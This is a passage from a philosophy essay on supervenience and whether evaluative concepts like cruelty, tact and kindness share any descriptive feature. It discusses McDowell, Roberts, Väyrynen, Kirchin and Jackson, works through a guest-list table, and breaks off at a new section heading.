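# Evaluative Concepts Without a Common Descriptive Feature, and Whether They Can Be Learned from Descriptions

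## Evaluative and descriptive concepts, and what supervenience says

Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and leaving someone off a guest list can all be cruel, but the acts otherwise look quite different. Philosophers disagree about whether cruel acts share any feature that a person could describe without using a word such as "cruel", "wrong" or "unjustified". They disagree in the same way about kindness, tact, courage and goodness. The dispute also matters for learning, because a child, a visitor to an unfamiliar society or a computer program may have to learn the concept of cruelty from descriptions of past cases. Learning it this way seems to require that the descriptions have something in common that the learner can find.

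Pain is not what cruel acts have in common. The kick hurts the dog's body, but the teasing embarrasses, and the person left off the list may never hear about the party. A dentist also causes pain without cruelty. Requiring that the pain or harm be needless excludes the dentist, but "needless" seems to mean something like "unjustified", which is itself evaluative. Debbie Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, gives a similar explanation: an action is wrong because it is cruel, and cruel because it is the gratuitous harming of an innocent person, where "gratuitous" means unjustified and "innocent" means having done nothing wrong. The philosopher Margaret Little made the general point, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* endorses, that people would struggle to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their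 understanding of "cruel". That struggle is only weak evidence that they share no descriptive feature, because the common description might be long, odd, or so far unnoticed.

### Evaluative and descriptive, thick and thin

Evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, right, wrong, cruel and tactful, are the ones people use to assess things. Descriptive terms include "square", "gold", "wombat" and "unequal in income". These examples are easy to sort, but it is hard to define the distinction in a way everyone accepts, because philosophers disagree about what evaluative terms express. Non-cognitivists hold roughly that calling an act wrong mainly expresses something like disapproval, which is no more true or false than a command. Cognitivists hold that "wrong" expresses a belief, which may be true, so someone who evaluates an act may also be describing it. Defining descriptive terms as those that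 state facts and evaluative terms as those that express attitudes therefore means siding with the non-cognitivists.

Replacing "descriptive" with "natural" does not help much because, as Roberts (2011) points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, evaluative properties might themselves be natural. Someone could hold, for example, that being bad just is being painful. Roberts simply contrasts the evaluative with the non-evaluative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls this kind of distinction weak, since it leaves open whether evaluations can be factual. In the weak sense, a descriptive feature is one that a person can state without evaluative words, and the question about cruelty needs this sense. Some cases are disputed. The Stanford entry counts "painful" as plausibly descriptive, whereas Roberts thinks that philosophers who share the view she sets out will treat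 "suffering" as evaluative. If they are right, even "cruelty is the infliction of suffering" fails as a purely descriptive account.

Evaluative concepts differ in how much descriptive content they have. Someone who hears that an act was selfish learns that the agent put herself ahead of others, while someone who hears that it was bad learns almost nothing else about it. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick concept" in 1985 for concepts like selfish, cruel and courageous, which combine evaluation with substantial descriptive content. Thin concepts, such as good and wrong, have little such content. R. M. Hare had drawn a similar line in 1952 between secondarily and primarily evaluative words. Roberts suggests that thickness comes in degrees and depends on how narrow a range of things a concept can apply to. Almost anything can be good, but perhaps only actions can be right, and only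 a much smaller class of actions can be tactful.

The sense of a term is what someone grasps in understanding it, and its extension is everything, actual and possible, to which it correctly applies. "Water" and "H2O" have the same extension but different senses, since people understood "water" before there was any chemistry. A description might therefore match "cruel" in two ways. It could be part of what "cruel" means, in which case competent speakers ought to be able to produce it with some effort. Or it could pick out exactly the cruel acts without being any part of the meaning, in which case someone would have to discover it. Failing to find a definition counts against the first possibility much more than against the second.

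### What supervenience says

Nearly everyone accepts a weaker link between evaluation and description, whether or not a common feature can be found. *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement exactly like this one, with the same sum, method, trust between client and manager, use of the money, and consequences, could not be right. Hare's own example, which Franzén repeats in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, is that if St Francis is a good man, anyone exactly like him in every non-evaluative respect must also be good.

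The general principle is that there is no evaluative difference without a descriptive difference, and philosophers say that the evaluative *supervenes* on the descriptive. It comes in an individual and a global form:

- **Individual supervenience:** if two possible things (acts, people, situations) are alike in all descriptive respects, they are alike in all evaluative respects.
- **Global supervenience:** if two possible worlds have the same pattern of descriptive features throughout, they have the same pattern of evaluative features throughout.

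A possible world is a complete way things might be. The individual principle as stated is "strong" because it compares things across worlds. A "weak" version compares things only within a single world. It would allow rightness to go with maximising happiness in one world and with obeying Kant's categorical imperative in another, as long as the same standard held throughout each world. Franzén holds that Hare, and Simon Blackburn after him, mistakenly took supervenience to be weak.

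The choice between the individual and global principles matters because context can affect whether an evaluative concept applies. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether a piece of paper is a genuine dollar bill depends on who printed it and where, as well as on the ink, so a perfect counterfeit is still a counterfeit. Teasing seems similar, since the same words in the same tone may be affectionate between old friends who trade insults and cruel to someone whose father died last week. The individual principle is therefore plausible only if the "descriptive respects" include an act's relations to its surroundings. Roberts argues that if there is no limit on which parts of the context can change a verdict, those surroundings must include the entire world, and the individual principle becomes trivial; the global principle is not affected.

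Both principles concern properties, meaning how acts and people really are. In 1988 James Klagge distinguished them from *ascriptive* supervenience, a claim about judges. This is the claim that anyone who believes two cases are descriptively identical but evaluates them differently is making a mistake. Philosophers have understood the mistake as a false judgment, an unjustified one, a misuse of evaluative words, or a moral failing. A person can accept the ascriptive claim while denying that there are any evaluative properties, which is why it appeals to non-cognitivists. It is also easy to satisfy, since a judge who thinks that everybody ought always to do whatever he wants is consistent.

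Gideon Rosen has called supervenience the least controversial thesis in metaethics, the study of what moral thought and talk are about, but it has dissenters. Roberts (2018) argues that none of the usual arguments shows supervenience to be true simply in virtue of evaluative concepts. One of these, the argument from consistency, relies on the claim that a rational judge must reach the same verdict whenever the same reasons are present. Roberts grants this claim, but the argument also requires the reasons to be descriptive, and people often give reasons that are not, such as that an act was wrong because it was cruel or a belief was unjustified because it was gullible. Defenders usually answer that such reasons must ultimately rest on descriptive facts, and Roberts replies that nothing in the concepts guarantees this. This is a good objection to treating supervenience as a truth about concepts.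 It does much less to show that supervenience is false, and it includes no example of two descriptively identical acts of which only one is cruel.

### Covariation and dependence

Most people who accept supervenience also think the kick was cruel *because* of what it did to the dog and why the kicker did it. This is a stronger claim, since it means that the cruelty depends on the pain and not the other way around. Supervenience means only that two sets of features vary together.

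Two examples from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science show that one thing can supervene on another without being fixed by it. Circles cannot differ in area without differing in radius, or in radius without differing in area, so area and radius supervene on each other. But they cannot each fix the other. Similarly, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, even though her T-shirt has nothing to do with arithmetic. This is because the arithmetic cannot differ at all, and so cannot differ without a difference in Sara's clothes.

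Suppose a learner knows that cruelty supervenes on descriptive features. She then knows that whenever one act is cruel and another is not, the acts differ in some descriptive feature. But she can't tell from this alone whether the relevant difference is the victim's pain, the agent's motive, or even something seemingly irrelevant, such as the day of the week.

### A function from descriptions to verdicts

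Strong individual supervenience holds exactly when the correct verdict on an act is a function of its complete description. Let *D* be the set of complete descriptions of possible acts, surroundings included, and let the verdicts be "cruel" and "not cruel". For each description *d* in *D*, let *f*(*d*) be the correct verdict on an act that fits *d*. This defines a function only if no description ever receives two verdicts, which strong individual supervenience guarantees. Conversely, if there is such a function, acts with the same description must receive the same verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* makes the same point in terms of determination, where sameness in the base implies sameness in whatever supervenes on it.

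The varieties of supervenience differ in the kind of function they require. Strong supervenience requires one function for all possible worlds, while weak supervenience allows a different function for each world. In global supervenience, the function takes a description of a whole world and gives the pattern of verdicts across it. Ascriptive supervenience requires a judge's verdicts to be a function of the descriptions she accepts, whether or not that function is the correct one.

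A list that pairs each input with an output is a function, even without a formula. Suppose a host leaves a colleague off a guest list, and the answers to three yes-or-no questions describe the case completely. There are then eight possible cases. The table shows two sets of verdicts on them. The first is meant to be fairly sensible, and the second is deliberately scrambled.

| Case | Does the colleague find out? | Does the host invite everyone else? | Did the colleague ask to stay off the list? | Sensible verdict | Scrambled verdict |
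|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | not cruel | cruel |
| 2 | no | no | yes | not cruel | not cruel |
| 3 | no | yes | no | cruel | not cruel |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | not cruel | cruel |
| 5 | yes | no | no | not cruel | not cruel |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | not cruel | cruel |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | cruel | not cruel |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | not cruel | not cruel |

Supervenience holds in both columns, since every combination of answers has exactly one verdict. The sensible column follows a short rule: leaving the colleague out is cruel when the host invites everyone else and the colleague did not ask to stay off the list. The scrambled column has no comparable rule. Any two of its cruel cases (1, 4 and 6) differ in two answers, so no two can be combined into a simpler condition, and a rule that lists the cruel combinations must give all three in full.

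A ninth party could have the same answers as case 3 but a different correct verdict without violating supervenience. Suppose the host invites everyone except the colleague, who has made no request and suspects nothing, because it is a surprise party for her. This party differs from case 3 in a descriptive feature that the three questions missed, and supervenience requires the same verdict only when the complete descriptions match. A learner who sees only the three answers cannot get both parties right, however good her memory.

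The sensible column also illustrates holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour in one case and count against, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason at all. In the table, inviting everyone else makes the omission cruel if the colleague made no request, but makes no difference if she did. The scrambled column is more extreme, because the colleague's finding out changes case 1 from cruel to not cruel and case 2 from not cruel to cruel.

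Some philosophers have argued from holism that evaluation is not codifiable, meaning that no finite, usable set of rules in descriptive terms captures it. The sensible column is a small counterexample to that inference, since its features interact and a one-line rule still covers them. Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, make the same reply using Kant. On one reading of Kant, a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only where the categorical imperative permits it, which combines holism with a principle. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known opponent of principles, answers that under holism any such principle would be a "cosmic accident". Whether it would be an accident depends on what evaluative properties are, which holism alone does not determine.

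The word "codification" also has a looser use. Sukristiono (2025), in *Debunking Moral Generalism*, applies it to any generalisation from descriptions to moral status, including rules of thumb with exceptions. Sukristiono notes that John McDowell reserves the word for exhaustive principles from which a verdict can be deduced. Rough rules about cruelty plainly exist, so the dispute is over whether there are exhaustive ones.

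Strictly speaking, even the scrambled column is codifiable, because its eight lines fit on a card. But each further yes-or-no question doubles the number of lines, so thirty questions produce more than a billion, and a complete description of an act and its surroundings would require far more than thirty questions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* considers the limiting case, in which the only descriptive condition that matches wrongness is an infinitely long list of complete descriptions of worlds. Generalists and their opponents mostly agree that such a list is not a moral principle. It is full of irrelevant detail, it explains nothing, and no one could use it.

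Particularism, which Dancy defends, is the view that moral judgment does not depend on true general principles linking descriptive features to verdicts. Some particularists also deny that any such principles exist. Both versions are compatible with supervenience. A particularist can accept that *f* exists for cruelty and that every cruel act is cruel because of its own descriptive features. They can still leave open, as McDowell does, whether any descriptive feature groups the cruel acts together.

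## The claim that evaluative concepts have no descriptive shape

McDowell raised this possibility in a 1981 paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". He was arguing against a picture of evaluation that he found in Hare and in J. L. Mackie, who thought that people project values onto a world that contains none. On this picture, someone who calls an act cruel detects a feature that the act has whatever anyone feels about it, and takes a certain attitude to that feature. McDowell called the separation of these two components "disentangling". If disentangling is always possible, every evaluative concept has a matching feature that its users detect, and a person could in principle detect that feature without having the attitude.

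Supervenience means that no cruel act could have failed to be cruel without some descriptive difference. McDowell thought it was a mistake to infer from this that a matching descriptive feature exists. In the passage that Roberts and others start from, he points out that supervenience requires only that a person who gives two acts different verdicts can find some descriptive difference between those two. The difference may be the victim's age for one pair of acts and what the agent knew for another. The cruel acts therefore need not form "a kind recognisable as such at the level supervened upon", which here is the descriptive level. However many cruel acts someone described, there might still be no way to group exactly those acts together in descriptive terms. She might have to understand "cruel" to see why they belong together.

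The scrambled column in the guest-list table is a rough model of this, since it satisfies supervenience but has no short rule for its cruel cases. The model is misleading in one respect, because its verdicts were arbitrary, whereas McDowell thinks that cruel acts really do belong together. He suggests that someone who understands cruelty might see order in cases that look scrambled to someone who reads only the descriptions.

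English may have no descriptive word for exactly the cruel acts, but someone could invent one by stipulating that an act is "dax" whenever it is cruel, with no disapproval implied. McDowell answers in a footnote that people might be unable to learn such a word except by way of the evaluative one. Suppose a pupil asks whether a certain practical joke is dax. If the teacher's only test is whether the joke is cruel, the pupil can learn "dax" only by learning "cruel" and then leaving out the disapproval. The new word applies to the right acts, but it doesn't help someone who lacks the concept of cruelty to acquire it.

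### What a shape is

Pekka Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context* (2014), credits the word "shapelessness" to Simon Blackburn, whose reply to McDowell appeared the same year as McDowell's paper. Roberts explains that the shape of a concept is the real resemblance between all the things that fall under it. Acts can resemble each other whether or not any language has a word for the resemblance. If cruelty is descriptively shapeless, people have no word for the descriptive resemblance between all cruel acts because, as Roberts puts it, "it is not there".

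This goes further than McDowell's footnote. People might be unable to learn a coined word on its own because they are bad at noticing a resemblance that does exist. In that case, a learner with a better memory or sharper senses might still find the resemblance, which no learner could do if there were none.

Cruel acts can have much in common and still lack a descriptive shape, because a shape has to belong to all of them and to nothing else. Roberts borrows an example from Blackburn about people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. Everyone they sneer at is fat, but they make an exception for the tenor Pavarotti, whom they find impossible to despise. An observer who noticed only the fatness would therefore apply the sneering word to too many people. Tact is a harder case, since it is not obvious that tactful acts share even one descriptive feature. Roberts observes that it can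 be tactful to leave a conversation without drawing attention to oneself, and also to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone may be impolite but tactful if it saves him from a blunder. "Showing concern for other people's feelings" is a reasonable first guide to tact, but someone can show plenty of concern and still be very tactless.

Roberts adds that evaluative concepts do have an *evaluative* shape, since tactful acts resemble one another in being tactful. This can sound empty, and her comparison with animals helps only a little. The features that make something an animal may vary between species and have nothing in common, but Roberts still counts "animal" as having a non-evaluative shape, because being an animal is itself a non-evaluative resemblance. The only difference between this resemblance and the one among tactful acts then seems to be that the second counts as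 evaluative. Väyrynen develops this suspicion into an objection to the idea that shapelessness has something special to do with evaluation.

McDowell's own example is a virtue, so many philosophers have read him as writing about thick concepts. Roberts argues that McDowell had all evaluative concepts in mind, including thin ones, and the passages McDowell cites from Mackie are about thin ones. If "good" is shapeless, then "tactful" might be shapeless merely because its meaning includes "good". Roberts gives an analysis of this kind, on which a tactful act has something to do with other people's feelings and is good because of some features of that sort, where those features have no descriptive shape. "Tactful" is then shapeless, but a philosopher can still divide it into a descriptive part and a thin evaluation. So the shapelessness of thick concepts does not establish that they are indivisible.

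### Meaning and extension

McDowell wrote that seeing why certain acts belong together may require understanding the evaluative term, and "understanding" can mean two things here. If it means grasping the sense of "cruel", he is claiming that the word's meaning does not include any descriptive way of grouping cruel acts. If it means something more demanding, such as knowing which acts really are cruel, he is claiming that no descriptive similarity unites cruel acts, even one outside the word's meaning. Alexander Miller calls these the intensional and extensional readings. According to Väyrynen, both Miller and Gerald Lang think McDowell confused them.

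Understanding an evaluative word is different from knowing which things it applies to. Two people who both understand the word "cruel" can disagree about whether bullfighting is cruel, and at least one of them is then wrong about bullfighting. So a claim about what they both understand is not a claim about which acts are cruel, or about what those acts share.

Väyrynen argues that nearly every use philosophers have made of shapelessness requires the claim about extension. They have used shapelessness against non-cognitivism, for example, but a non-cognitivist can accept the claim about meaning and agree that the meaning of "cruel" does not include a descriptive grouping. Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, says that getting from natural facts to moral verdicts takes moral standards as well as a grasp of concepts, so that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". Philosophers have also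 used shapelessness against the view that goodness is identical to some descriptive property, such as pleasantness. Someone who holds this view can also accept the claim about meaning, because she can say that the identity, like that of water and H2O, is a discovery and not part of what the word means. The claim about meaning also does not support holism about reasons, because whether a joke's being funny is a reason to tell it depends on the reasons themselves and not on what any word means.

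McDowell's choice of opponents also suggests that he wanted the stronger claim. As Roberts explains, Hare thought that a descriptive classification was part of the meaning of each evaluative word, while Mackie thought that the classification existed but was not part of the meaning. McDowell took himself to be undermining both views, and only the claim about extension could undermine Mackie's.

Väyrynen therefore states the shapelessness thesis as follows. No "independently intelligible non-evaluative relations of real similarity" unite the extension of an evaluative term or concept, whether or not anyone supposed that its meaning included them. Each part of this excludes something:

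- **Extension** takes in possible cases as well as actual ones, so a description that happens to fit every cruel act committed so far would not give cruelty a shape if it failed for some possible act.
- **Independently intelligible** excludes words like "dax", which a person can understand only by way of "cruel".
- **Real similarity** excludes arbitrary collections, such as a long list of unrelated acts joined by "or". People who disagree about which collections are arbitrary will also disagree about whether cruelty has a shape.

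On a purely metaphysical version of the thesis, the things that have a given evaluative property share no descriptive similarity, whether or not anyone has ever had a concept of that property. Väyrynen sets this version aside because most of the literature is about the correct application of terms. In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) complains that defenders of shapelessness often move from claims about concepts to claims about properties, starting with how people use the concept of kindness and ending with kindness as a real feature of the world. This is a large step, because someone could accept that no description can replace the concept and still think that nothing in the world corresponds to it.

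### Complexity, the is-ought gap and non-naturalism

Väyrynen separates the thesis from several familiar views that sound like it. One is that the descriptive pattern behind cruelty is too complicated for people to state or even think. If there is such a pattern, cruelty has a shape and the thesis is false. Defenders mean the thesis as a claim about what is possible in principle, so the limits of English or of the human brain don't matter. But a very complicated pattern and no pattern at all could look the same to anyone trying to learn the concept.

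The thesis also doesn't follow from the is-ought gap, the view that purely descriptive premises never support an evaluative conclusion. Suppose someone believes that an act is wrong if and only if it reduces total happiness, and that happiness is a descriptive matter. She then thinks wrongness has a descriptive shape. She can still accept the gap if she holds that her belief linking wrongness to happiness is itself evaluative, and that no description of the world supports it without moral argument.

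Non-naturalism, the view that evaluative properties are not natural ones, is compatible with a descriptive shape for similar reasons. A non-naturalist can hold that all and only good things increase utility, where utility is described in non-evaluative terms, as long as she does not identify being good with increasing utility. Väyrynen notes that G. E. Moore, the best-known non-naturalist, allowed for this. A naturalist can also accept shapelessness. If cruelty is a natural property that only evaluative words can express, then cruel acts share a natural feature, namely cruelty, without sharing any that descriptive terms can express.

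### Kirchin's chocolate example

Examples make the thesis attractive, and Kirchin discusses one at length. A young child desperately wants some chocolate, and an adult refuses to share it, which might be cruel. But if the adult refuses because the chocolate might rot the child's teeth, refusing can be kind. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings and she needs comforting, it might be kinder to share the chocolate despite the risk to her teeth. It might even be kind to give her more than her fair share, if nothing else will stop her crying and she is unlikely to learn a bad habit from it. Kirchin thinks that facts like these could go on reversing the verdict indefinitely.

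He uses the example to cast doubt on attempts to capture kindness with a list of descriptive features. Suppose someone lists the descriptive features of every kind act so far. On her list, an act might count as kind if it has features *a*, *b* and *c*, or *b*, *c* and *d*, or *e*, *f* and *g*, and so on. The next kind act may have a combination that is not on the list. Or the next act may have *a*, *b* and *c* together with a further feature *x* that makes it cruel, and the list will wrongly classify it as kind.

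She could protect the entries by making each one a complete description of an act and its surroundings, but then hardly any new act would match an entry. She could instead keep the entries short and add "and nothing else relevant is going on" to each, but deciding what is relevant to kindness seems to require understanding kindness.

Kirchin says the argument should not depend on human limitations. If there were only five ways for an act to be kind, or 20,005, a patient person could eventually list them all. He concludes that the argument needs infinitely many *ways* of being kind. Infinitely many kind acts would not be enough, since they might all be kind in one of a few ways.

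Even infinitely many ways of being kind probably would not make kindness shapeless in Roberts's sense, because the thesis is about whether the ways resemble one another, not how many there are. Suppose an airline charges extra for any bag whose length, width and height add up to more than 150 centimetres. Infinitely many combinations of measurements lead to the charge, and adding a few centimetres to the width can be decisive for one bag and make no difference to another. Yet one short descriptive rule covers them all. Conversely, a finite list of 20,005 ways of being kind might have entries with nothing in common.

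The facts in the chocolate example are not obviously random, either. The child's teeth, hurt feelings and tears all concern how she feels or will feel. Someone might propose that refusing is kind when it spares the child more distress than it causes. A defender of shapelessness can answer with an adult who refuses out of greed and happens to prevent a toothache, which spares the child distress but is not kind. If the proposer then adds a clause about motives, the defender has to find another counterexample. Perhaps the counterexamples never run out, as Kirchin's defender expects. But we would also see three or four reversals if kindness had a moderately complicated descriptive shape. In the guest-list table, for example, the features in the sensible column interact, yet the column follows a one-line rule.

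### Outrunning, and what might explain it

Kirchin says that a concept like kindness may "outrun" any description of the acts that people call kind. Väyrynen separates this observation from the shapelessness thesis. Outrunning means that a person who doesn't understand cruelty cannot reliably tell whether a new case is cruel just from the descriptive features of other cruel cases. Suppose she learns that competent people call three acts cruel but not another three. Even if she notices something that the first three share and the others lack, she may not be able to pick out the next three cruel acts. Shapelessness is one explanation, since she cannot find a descriptive pattern if none exists.

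The observation could also be about either the meaning of "cruel" or its extension. On the weaker reading, a person cannot project "cruel" to new cases from descriptions alone unless she grasps the sense of the word. We can explain this without the thesis about extension by supposing that the sense does not include a descriptive pattern. On the stronger reading, the descriptive features of past cases are an unreliable guide to new cases, whether those features come from the meaning of the word or from further investigation. Only the stronger reading supports the thesis about extension. Väyrynen also has to assume that competent users are right about which acts are cruel. If they make mistakes, a learner who fails to predict what they say might be failing to predict their mistakes.

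Even on the stronger reading, other explanations are possible. Six acts may be too few. The descriptions may leave out whatever made the difference, as the three questions about the guest list left out the fact that the party was a surprise for the colleague. Or there may be a descriptive pattern that is very hard to detect. Roberts describes an account of tact on which this last explanation would be correct. On this account, the meaning of "tactful" specifies only the general sort of feature that makes acts tactful, and a definite set of descriptive features of that sort determines which acts are tactful. Someone who looked only at the descriptions could then work out which acts are tactful, but would be very unlikely to. So a learner's failure would look much the same on this account as on the shapelessness thesis, at least until somebody found the pattern.

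Väyrynen suggests a further explanation, that many concepts outrun descriptions which avoid them, including concepts such as "painful" that he does not count as evaluative. The inference from outrunning to shapelessness is only as strong as the reasons for rejecting other explanations of outrunning. McDowell and Roberts find it implausible that an outsider who observes a community without engaging with its evaluations could learn to predict its verdicts. This gives the observation of outrunning more force, but it does not by itself show that there is no pattern rather than one that is hard to find.

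### How much direct argument there is

There is little direct argument for shapelessness, and McDowell does not claim to have one. Roberts reads his paper as an attempt to remove the prejudice that evaluative practice is rational only if a descriptive classification lies behind it. People fear that without such a classification we would be left with "a kind of sounding off" instead of real judgments, as McDowell puts it in a phrase quoted in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007). McDowell tries to dispel the fear with considerations from Wittgenstein about what it is to follow any rule, in arithmetic as much as in ethics. If he succeeds, calling something cruel could be a real judgment even if cruelty is shapeless, but this would not show that cruelty is shapeless. Roberts accepts this, and adds that nobody has a knockdown argument against shapelessness either.

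Kirchin, who is sympathetic to the thesis, asks how strong a claim the examples can support. He finds two versions in the literature. The strong version is that evaluative concepts certainly have no descriptive match. The moderate version is that they probably have none, and that a thorough investigation would confirm this. Miller had objected that philosophers who believe in a descriptive match expect to discover it by investigating the world and thinking hard about morality, so reflection on concepts cannot prove them wrong. Kirchin replies that the moderate version was meant as a prediction of what the investigation would find, not as a proof.

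Kirchin rejects both versions of the claim for the same reason. The strong version is that no one can restate evaluative concepts in descriptive terms without already understanding them. Its defenders argue that these concepts reflect human interests which only evaluative words can express, or that there are infinitely many ways to be kind. The only evidence Kirchin finds for either is the chocolate example and others like it. But people take that example to show that the reversals never end only if they already doubt that a description could capture kindness. So the argument either assumes what it is meant to prove or is one claim stated three times. The weaker version, which replaces "certainly" with "probably", fails too because it relies on the same evidence. Someone with the opposite hunch can point out that scientists have often found a common explanation for things that seemed to have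 nothing in common.

Kirchin defends the weaker claim that evaluative concepts *could* be shapeless. Suppose a person has a descriptive list that fits every kind act she has met. She can never be sure that the list is complete, because the next kind act might not fit. Yet most people are fairly confident in their judgments about kindness. Kirchin finds this confidence strange if they are following a descriptive pattern that they cannot state and would not know they had found. He thinks it makes more sense if they recognise kindness itself.

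This is not very persuasive as it stands. People often apply a concept confidently without being able to state a rule for it. Fluent speakers, for example, confidently distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, though few of them could state the rules or would recognise a complete set. Kirchin concedes that a descriptive pattern might exist even if people could articulate it only poorly. He suggests that a long enough run of reversals might shift the burden of proof onto those who believe in the pattern, but admits that this is not decisive and that he is unsure how neutral readers will respond. The burden seems to shift less for "kind", for which we can at least think of candidate descriptions, than for "good", which applies to almost anything.

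Väyrynen says he does not know whether the thesis is true.

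## Does supervenience supply a descriptive property anyway?

Frank Jackson thinks supervenience is enough to give every evaluative concept a descriptive match. His method for rightness, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), is to describe every possible right act completely and join the descriptions with "or". McDowell had suggested that there may be no descriptive way to group exactly the things an evaluative term applies to, and Jackson's construction seems to be one. Jaegwon Kim used similar reasoning in 1984, and Bart Streumer has since extended Jackson's argument from moral properties to all normative ones, such as being a reason to believe something.

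### Building the predicate

For rightness, the argument has six steps:

1. Two possible acts cannot differ in rightness unless they also differ in some descriptive respect, which may be a difference in their surroundings.
2. Each possible right act has a complete description in purely descriptive terms, which covers the act and the whole world in which it occurs. Call these descriptions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on.
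3. The predicate "is *d*₁ or *d*₂ or *d*₃ or ..." contains no evaluative words, so it is descriptive. Call it *L*, for "list".
4. Necessarily, an act is right if and only if it is *L*.
5. Predicates that necessarily apply to exactly the same things ascribe the same property.
6. So rightness is a descriptive property.

Step 4 follows from the earlier steps. If an act is right, its complete description is on the list, so the act is *L*. Conversely, if an act is *L*, it fits the complete description of some right act, so by supervenience it must also be right. *L* lists every description to which the function *f* assigns the verdict "right".

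The same construction works on the guest-list table. We can write each case as its three answers in order, with N for no and Y for yes. In the sensible column, leaving the colleague out is cruel if and only if the case is NYN or YYN. In the scrambled column, it is cruel if and only if the case is NNN, NYY or YNY. Both predicates are descriptive and each matches its column in every case, although only the sensible column follows a short rule.

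Jackson starts from global supervenience, which compares whole worlds. In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) objects that step 4 does not follow from it. Global supervenience allows a perfectly symmetrical world in which two people, one on each side, keep exactly similar promises in exactly similar circumstances but only one of them acts rightly, provided that every world with the same descriptive pattern also contains one right act and one that is not right. The two acts share a complete description, so *L* applies to both, though only one is right. Step 4 therefore needs the individual principle, which rules out such a pair. Williamson considers the stronger principles more dubious than the global one, but few people would want to defend the possibility of the symmetrical world just to escape Jackson's conclusion.

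### A list that nobody could write

There are presumably infinitely many possible right acts, so *L* is infinitely long. Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, points out that there may be too many entries to label with whole numbers. If a particle can be at any point along a line, there are more possible arrangements of particles than there are whole numbers. Jackson does not assume that any procedure could generate the entries one by one.

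This troubles some philosophers, but Glanzberg (2018) notes in *Supervenience and Infinitary Logic* that logicians tend to react differently, because they have studied infinitely long combinations in depth. An infinite "or" works like a short one, in that the whole predicate applies to an act when at least one of its parts does. *L* can therefore have a definite extension even though no one could finish saying it. Streumer goes further and lets an object or property serve as its own name when no possible language has a word for it, much as the sages in *Gulliver's Travels* converse by holding up objects.

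A better objection is that someone compiling the list could decide which possible acts to include only by judging which acts are right. Majors (2005), in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties*, makes this point about goodness and concludes that goodness is not a descriptive property because no one can pick it out with descriptive resources alone. He adds that putting the finished predicate into the descriptive vocabulary as a new word would not help. Any property would then count as descriptive, since someone could always add a word for it.

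This objection seems to confuse what someone needs to know to make a list with what the list contains. Suppose Ann writes down the names of everyone she trusts. Anyone else would have to find out whom she trusts before writing the same list, but it contains only names, and a stranger can use it to look someone up. Similarly, *L* could contain nothing but descriptions even if only a perfect moral judge could compile it. This reply doesn't help a learner, who wanted the list to find out which acts are right.

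Majors anticipates the complaint that facts about language do not settle what properties there are, so he offers another version of his requirement, on which things that share a descriptive property must have something descriptive in common. This version is more plausible, but his main reason for thinking that good things fail it is again that compiling the list takes evaluative knowledge. That does not show that good things have nothing descriptive in common. If utilitarianism is true, all right acts maximise happiness, and people would still need moral argument to discover this.

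### Triangular and trilateral

Most of the debate has been about step 5. In every possible world, a closed figure with straight sides is triangular (has three angles) if and only if it is trilateral (has three sides). Yet sides are not angles, so having three sides seems to be a different property from having three angles. Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* gives several such examples, including the pair of being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4. If even one of these pairs contains two properties, rightness might also be distinct from being *L*, although the same acts necessarily have both.

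Jackson and Streumer reply that each pair contains a single property, which people think of in two ways. Majors answers that this comes close to assuming what Jackson needs to prove, because the difference between sides and angles is a difference in the figures themselves. In *Hume's Dictum and Metaethics*, Moberger (2019) also defends the counterexamples against Streumer.

One of Jackson's further arguments for identifying rightness with a descriptive property is that a separate property would be morally idle. Suppose someone agrees that an action would kill many people and save no one, but says she cannot tell whether it is permissible until she knows whether it has an extra, non-descriptive property. Nobody would take her seriously. Majors accepts that, given any plausible moral theory, she has nothing more to find out, but says this shows only that permissibility supervenes on the descriptive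 facts, which everyone in the dispute already accepts.

Jackson also argues that people could never be justified in interpreting a speaker's word "right" as picking out the extra property, since a complete account of when and why she says it needs only descriptive terms. But an account of why someone makes a sound does not obviously settle what she means by it. Majors similarly replies that psychology may explain all her utterances without identifying the property they ascribe.

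The best argument for step 5 is probably that denying it threatens to produce far too many properties. People can construct endless predicates that necessarily apply to the same things, and it would be absurd if each ascribed a property of its own. Non-naturalists usually say that only some of them do, but then they must explain which ones. Suikkanen suggests applying Leibniz's law, on which things are identical if and only if they share all their properties, to properties themselves. The dispute is then about what properties are like. If a property is just a function that picks out a set of things in each possible world, being triangular and being trilateral are the same function and so the same property. If properties can also differ in other ways, such as whether they concern sides or angles, the two can be distinct.

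Jackson was more cautious about step 5 than Streumer is. He said that necessary coextension is a strong but not conclusive reason to identify ethical properties with natural ones. Jackson and Pettit (1995) similarly say in *Comments On Van Roojen* that the supervenience argument makes a very strong case but is not a proof.

### Abundant and natural properties

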